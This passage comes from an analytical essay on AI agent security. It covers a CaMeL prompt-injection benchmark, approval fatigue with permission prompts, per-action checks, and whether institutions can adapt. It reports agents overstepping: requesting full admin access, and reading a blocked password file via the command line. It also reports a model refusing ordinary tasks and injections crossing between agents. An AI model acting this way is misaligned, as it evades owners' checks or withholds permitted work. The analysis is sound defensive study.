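In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured both the protection and the lost work. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, so that a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. Each model attempted 97 ordinary tasks and then faced 949 cases with a planted instruction.

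| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
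| Average | 67.6% | 44.1% | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but it cut the number of tasks completed by almost half for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models most vulnerable without it. GPT-5.5 completed 84 tasks without CaMeL and 71 with it, and gained no measurable protection because none of the attacks worked on it in either case. CaMeL could still help GPT-5.5 against a determined attacker, who would adapt, because the attacks in this test were fixed. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 ordinary tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. Excluding refusals, it completed 91.1% of tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

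Most of the failures happened because CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads any data. If a hotel's page shows that the hotel is closed in March, an ordinary agent can look for another one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model already wrote that step into the program.

All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. The first agent treated a web page as untrusted data but then included the page's text in a request to the second agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data between agents through a separate channel. After that, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell further, to 66.0%.

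The experiment did not use CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so it tested whether an attacker could add new actions, but not whether the attacker could substitute a false address. Stricter rules would protect against more attacks but could also block more work.

Other tests suggest that the results depend heavily on the setup. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *INFUSE* (2026) added a simplified check based on CaMeL to programming agents that type free-form commands, and the check barely reduced successful attacks. It kept CaMeL's fixed rules but left out its interpreter and second model, so the result is weak evidence about the full system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a gap in the original design, which trusts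 whatever the user types. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, the planning model reads it as part of the request.

### Approval without reading

People who use agents rely more on simpler barriers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents and found that 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and only 20% logged or audited its actions. The respondents came mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so they do not represent all developers, let alone companies that deploy other kinds of agent.

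About 64% of the developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of even those who carefully checked the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the danger did not seem to help. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavier use of agents did not fully explain the difference.

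Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at risk, but that is unlikely to explain the decline during the session.

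Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it also runs any code hidden in the script. The paper found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it studied, most often because the user had switched on automatic approval.

People might pay more attention to an agent's approval requests if it made fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%, though that freedom is safe only if the owner has set up the sandbox correctly. People also seem to read requests that give them something to judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual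 permission requests.

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most approval requests with an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is large. Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests, but he worries about the remaining 11% and doubts it could recognise a malicious software package with normal-looking instructions. He would rather keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach.

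### Checking each action

Zero trust checks requests from inside the network too. But a hijacked agent can pass checks on the user and the device, because it works in its owner's account and often on its owner's machine. OpenAI's agents likewise used working logins to enter Hugging Face's systems. Checks on agents must therefore cover the action, including which data it uses, where the data will go and whether the task requires the action.

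In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An identity check would have allowed this, because Claude's credentials evidently let it request that role. Auto mode compared the role with the employee's request and blocked the attempt.

The developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had similar experiences with agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. Agents also tend to look for another route when a user refuses a request. Google's programming agent Antigravity, for instance, could not open a file of passwords with its normal tools, so it read the file through the command line. A check on one tool does little if another tool can do the same thing.

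Somebody still has to decide what each check should allow. Fixed rules are predictable, but CaMeL's users have to write and maintain them, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. The rules can also become as unmanageable as AstraZeneca's firewall rules. An AI check can adapt to the situation, but it will sometimes be wrong. It is probably sensible to use fixed rules for the few irreversible actions, an automated check for routine work, and human approval for rare decisions that a person has time to read. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on.

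## How strong is the case that institutions will adapt in time?

Barriers around an agent limit the damage when something goes wrong, but owners sometimes set them up badly or leave them off. People who would deploy agents anyway can point to the internet, which ran for decades on machines with known flaws and still prospered. They can argue that society adapted as problems appeared and will do so again.

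### Prosperity with insecure computers

In 2019 the mathematician and cryptographer Andrew Odlyzko published the essay *Cybersecurity is not very important*. In its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, he acknowledged that breaches were increasing but wrote that the world was "doing remarkably well overall" and had suffered none of the giant digital catastrophes that people kept predicting. He said society had coped mainly by adapting methods that worked in the physical world, and he expected this "chewing gum and baling wire" approach to continue.

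Odlyzko gave his reasons in an interview with Communications of the ACM the same year. Experts had for decades recommended backups, two-factor logins and staff training, which would have prevented most of the damaging attacks. Organisations neglected these measures because they mostly faced ordinary crime and ordinary mistakes, which companies and the police kept "within bounds". As crime moved online, spending on security rose. Odlyzko even saw an advantage in badly organised code, because intruders seldom get through it without leaving traces. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, let it escape from the Iranian facilities, and experts used its coding style and variable names to link it to the United States and Israel.

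Estimates of what attacks cost are too rough to test this argument properly. The one estimate for the 1988 worm has a high end 100 times its low end, and the damage from all internet worms is often described only as "billions of dollars". The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so even $10 billion of damage would be less than 0.01% of a year's output. Odlyzko's claim is plausible on that scale. Jardine (2017) likewise argued that the available evidence might not justify radical reforms.

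Odlyzko told an interviewer that there would "surely be a 'Cyber Pearl Harbor'" and that nobody could prevent every disaster, whether it came from an attack, a solar storm or a coding mistake. He wanted governments to concentrate on recovering quickly.

### Slow diffusion and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that a new AI capability changes the economy only after companies have built products, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean unimportant. In slides for a talk based on the essay, Narayanan expected AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". On readiness for catastrophic risks, he wrote, "We have work to do but we're on track."

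If AI spreads that slowly, institutions have time to adjust. But this reasoning doesn't cover attackers, because a criminal can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Their case for coping with misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

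People who expect institutions to adapt in time cite the internet as their main evidence. Worms were dealt with through bug bounties, safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing and better patching, without restricting who could use a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan add the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of inputs to find ones that make it fail. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

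Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful. For a while attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they call the US government's work on resilience "underwhelming". In November 2026 they founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that adapting would take "dramatic institutional change" and called resilience the most neglected defence. Narayanan had already said in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, for example because AI begins to automate AI research.

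Kapoor and Narayanan now argue that society can adapt if governments invest in adaptation, but that governments mostly have not. This is more cautious than saying that adaptation is "on track". *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects to their premise that AI's effects will be gradual, since effects that start gradually may not stay gradual.

### A network that survived

The internet is a popular precedent partly because it turned out well, so relying on it risks survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that survived it. Asbestos also came into wide use before institutions controlled it, and many of its victims fell ill decades after breathing it in, when the harm could not be undone. Someone who used asbestos as the precedent would expect much less from late adaptation.

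The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it seems. None occurred in the 31 years between the 1988 worm and Odlyzko's essay. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, that record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance above about 9% a year. At 9% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the following decade would be about 61%. The true annual chance may be far lower, but the 31-year record alone is not enough to establish that.

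Another difficulty is that the people who decided how much security to buy often did not bear the losses. Odlyzko inferred from organisations' choices that security was "important but not urgent", but those choices show only what each organisation expected to lose. In 2015, Chinese military hackers stole the personal information of some 22 million Americans with security clearances from the government's personnel office. Those people had no say in how the office protected their information, and they could not make it secret again. An economy can grow despite such losses, so growth is poor evidence that they were small.

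Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, uses that theft to argue the opposite of Odlyzko. In Schneier on Security's *What Will It Take?* (2023), he wrote that he had been waiting decades for an incident "big enough" to make legislators act seriously. Neither the theft nor the Mirai attacks a year later had been enough, although some governments later banned default passwords. Both men agree that large breaches changed little, but Odlyzko thinks this is because the breaches did not matter much, while Schneier thinks politicians neglected a real problem. Schneier's explanation is better for stolen personal data, because the victims could not make the decisions. Odlyzko has a stronger case about the catastrophes, which had not happened.

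### When people learn from failure

The 1988 worm led to the creation of a response team in 34 days because it was easy to notice, programmers could take it apart, and it destroyed no data. The new response teams then had more than a decade to organise before Code Red.

Where one of these advantages was missing, the internet's repairs were slower or less effective. The cameras that Mirai took over kept working, so their owners had no reason to fix them. Forged addresses hide which network an attack came from, so victims can't easily press that network to start filtering. Slammer exploited the same type of programming error that Code Red had exploited 18 months earlier. All these failures were small enough for people to carry on and try again.

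Learning by failure therefore seems to need four conditions:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. Investigators can trace its cause.
3. The damage is limited.
4. The repair arrives before the next, larger failure.

Schneier's examples suggest that even these are not sufficient, because whoever could make the repair must also have a reason to do so.

AI agents meet the first condition only in some cases. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents within days, but Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August. A hijacked assistant can leak a mailbox while still answering e-mail as usual.

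Complete logs could make the cause easier to trace than it was with human intruders, but the victim does not have them. The clues that gave away Stuxnet's makers may also become less useful. If thousands of attackers write their programs with the same few models, the style of the code will identify the model rather than the attacker.

Damage from control incidents has been limited so far. Odlyzko expected most attacks to stay small because only "sophisticated, well-resourced adversaries who have ample time to prepare" could launch a massive one. Agents weaken that argument, since they can supply skill and working hours to people who have neither. Limited damage is the third condition, and it matters most to the optimistic case because society can recover from a failure it notices late or traces badly, but may not recover from one that is too large.

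Developers can repair hosted models quickly, but a quick repair may be poor, as OpenAI learned after restarting its tests in July. Repairs that need a new law or an agreement between competitors take much longer, and the models change in the meantime.

### How much changes during a delay?

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the same task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

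METR's earlier *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave slower estimates, with a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023 and about 197 days over the whole record since 2019. The table shows how much task length would grow during different delays at each rate.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 days, from the 1988 worm to CERT | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
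| 5 months, about as long as Microsoft took to repair EchoLeak | 2.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 6.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 48 times | 13 times |

CERT opened about five weeks after the worm but 15 years after Metcalfe's warning in RFC 602, so whether it was a fast response depends on which event we count from. Today's models would hardly change in five weeks. Over 15 years at the current rate, the length of the tasks they can complete would double 50 times, from one hour of a person's work to more than 100 billion years. It would be absurd to extend the trend that far, but an institution that took 15 years to appear would be dealing with very different systems from the ones people first worried about.

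These figures illustrate delay but do not predict harm. A model that completes tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous, and rules written a year earlier may still work for it. For instance, a requirement to keep logs still applies when models improve.

The trend is fairly solid, but what it measures is disputed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it with more realistic uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although individual models' horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase in task length does not always represent the same increase in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

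A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The forecast length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In METR's own update, the models did badly on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

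This objection is more reassuring about jobs than about break-ins. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, because developers can train models on them automatically. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so progress in hacking probably follows METR's trend more closely than progress in office work does. Models lag at the kind of judgement needed to decide who must report an incident or to persuade rival companies to share their records. AI may therefore speed up attacks much more than it helps people build institutions faster.

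### AI on the defenders' side

Some defensive work is also easy for a computer to check. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software with fuzzers, which are programs that try many inputs but may miss one that causes a crash. A proof can cover every input up to a set size. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

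*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs written by Claude, some of which show that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input within a set limit. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4. In 2019, Odlyzko thought that people could verify small systems, such as those that run backups, but not the giant operating systems everyone relies on. The new proofs do not cover a giant operating system either, but they make verification practical for ordinary libraries, which is good news because memory errors have troubled programmers since 1972.

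A proof guarantees only what its specification states. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have Claude translate part of the company's agent software into a formal language, which led to 16 sets of repairs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way of finding bugs, but not yet proof that the program is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is writing down precisely what the program ought to do. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company and so stand to gain from the work that still needs experts, but their point is sound, because a library can be free of memory errors and still send a file to the wrong person.

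Proving that software meets its specification may not prevent prompt injection. An agent could obey a sentence in a stranger's e-mail while every program involved works exactly as specified, because nobody knows how to specify which English sentences a model should obey. Proofs could still help with the software around the model, such as CaMeL's interpreter, where an error could undo the whole defence.

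Users also have to adopt the safer software. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will reduce the cost of specifications and proofs, but that large projects and organisational inertia will remain obstacles for some time. Slow adoption also delayed most of the internet's late repairs. If AI produces patches faster than administrators install them, attackers get more published fixes to study, and systems are no safer until administrators install those fixes.

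### Slowing down or releasing in stages

Slower deployment would give institutions more time to adapt to each step in AI's progress. If the doubling time returned from 3.6 months to the earlier 197 days, the rise during a one-year delay would be less than fourfold instead of tenfold. Developers could also release in stages, giving a new model to defenders first or starting an agent with narrow powers and adding more after seeing how it fails. Staged release fits the conditions for learning from failure because it keeps early mistakes small and leaves time to trace them.

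Among the optimists, Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. But they object to relying on restrictions, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Keeping a capability from attackers for longer would require the government to control which models people may publish, and to tighten that control as the technology improved. The critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that it would be dangerous to slow defenders while adversaries press ahead.

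Both objections are reasonable arguments against a general slowdown, but neither justifies giving every agent broad powers at once. A company can keep an assistant from sending money without restricting anyone else's research, and defenders can get the new model before the public does.

How much a few months' head start would help depends on the work that needs doing. Suppose defenders get a new hacking model three months before attackers. The median repair time for the firewall and VPN flaws that Verizon tracked was 32 days, so organisations that patch at all would mostly have time to finish. Nearly half of those flaws were not fully fixed within the year, and three more months would not have helped owners who were not working on them. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak would have missed the three-month deadline by about two months, and America's unfinished rule on reporting break-ins would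 have missed it by much more.
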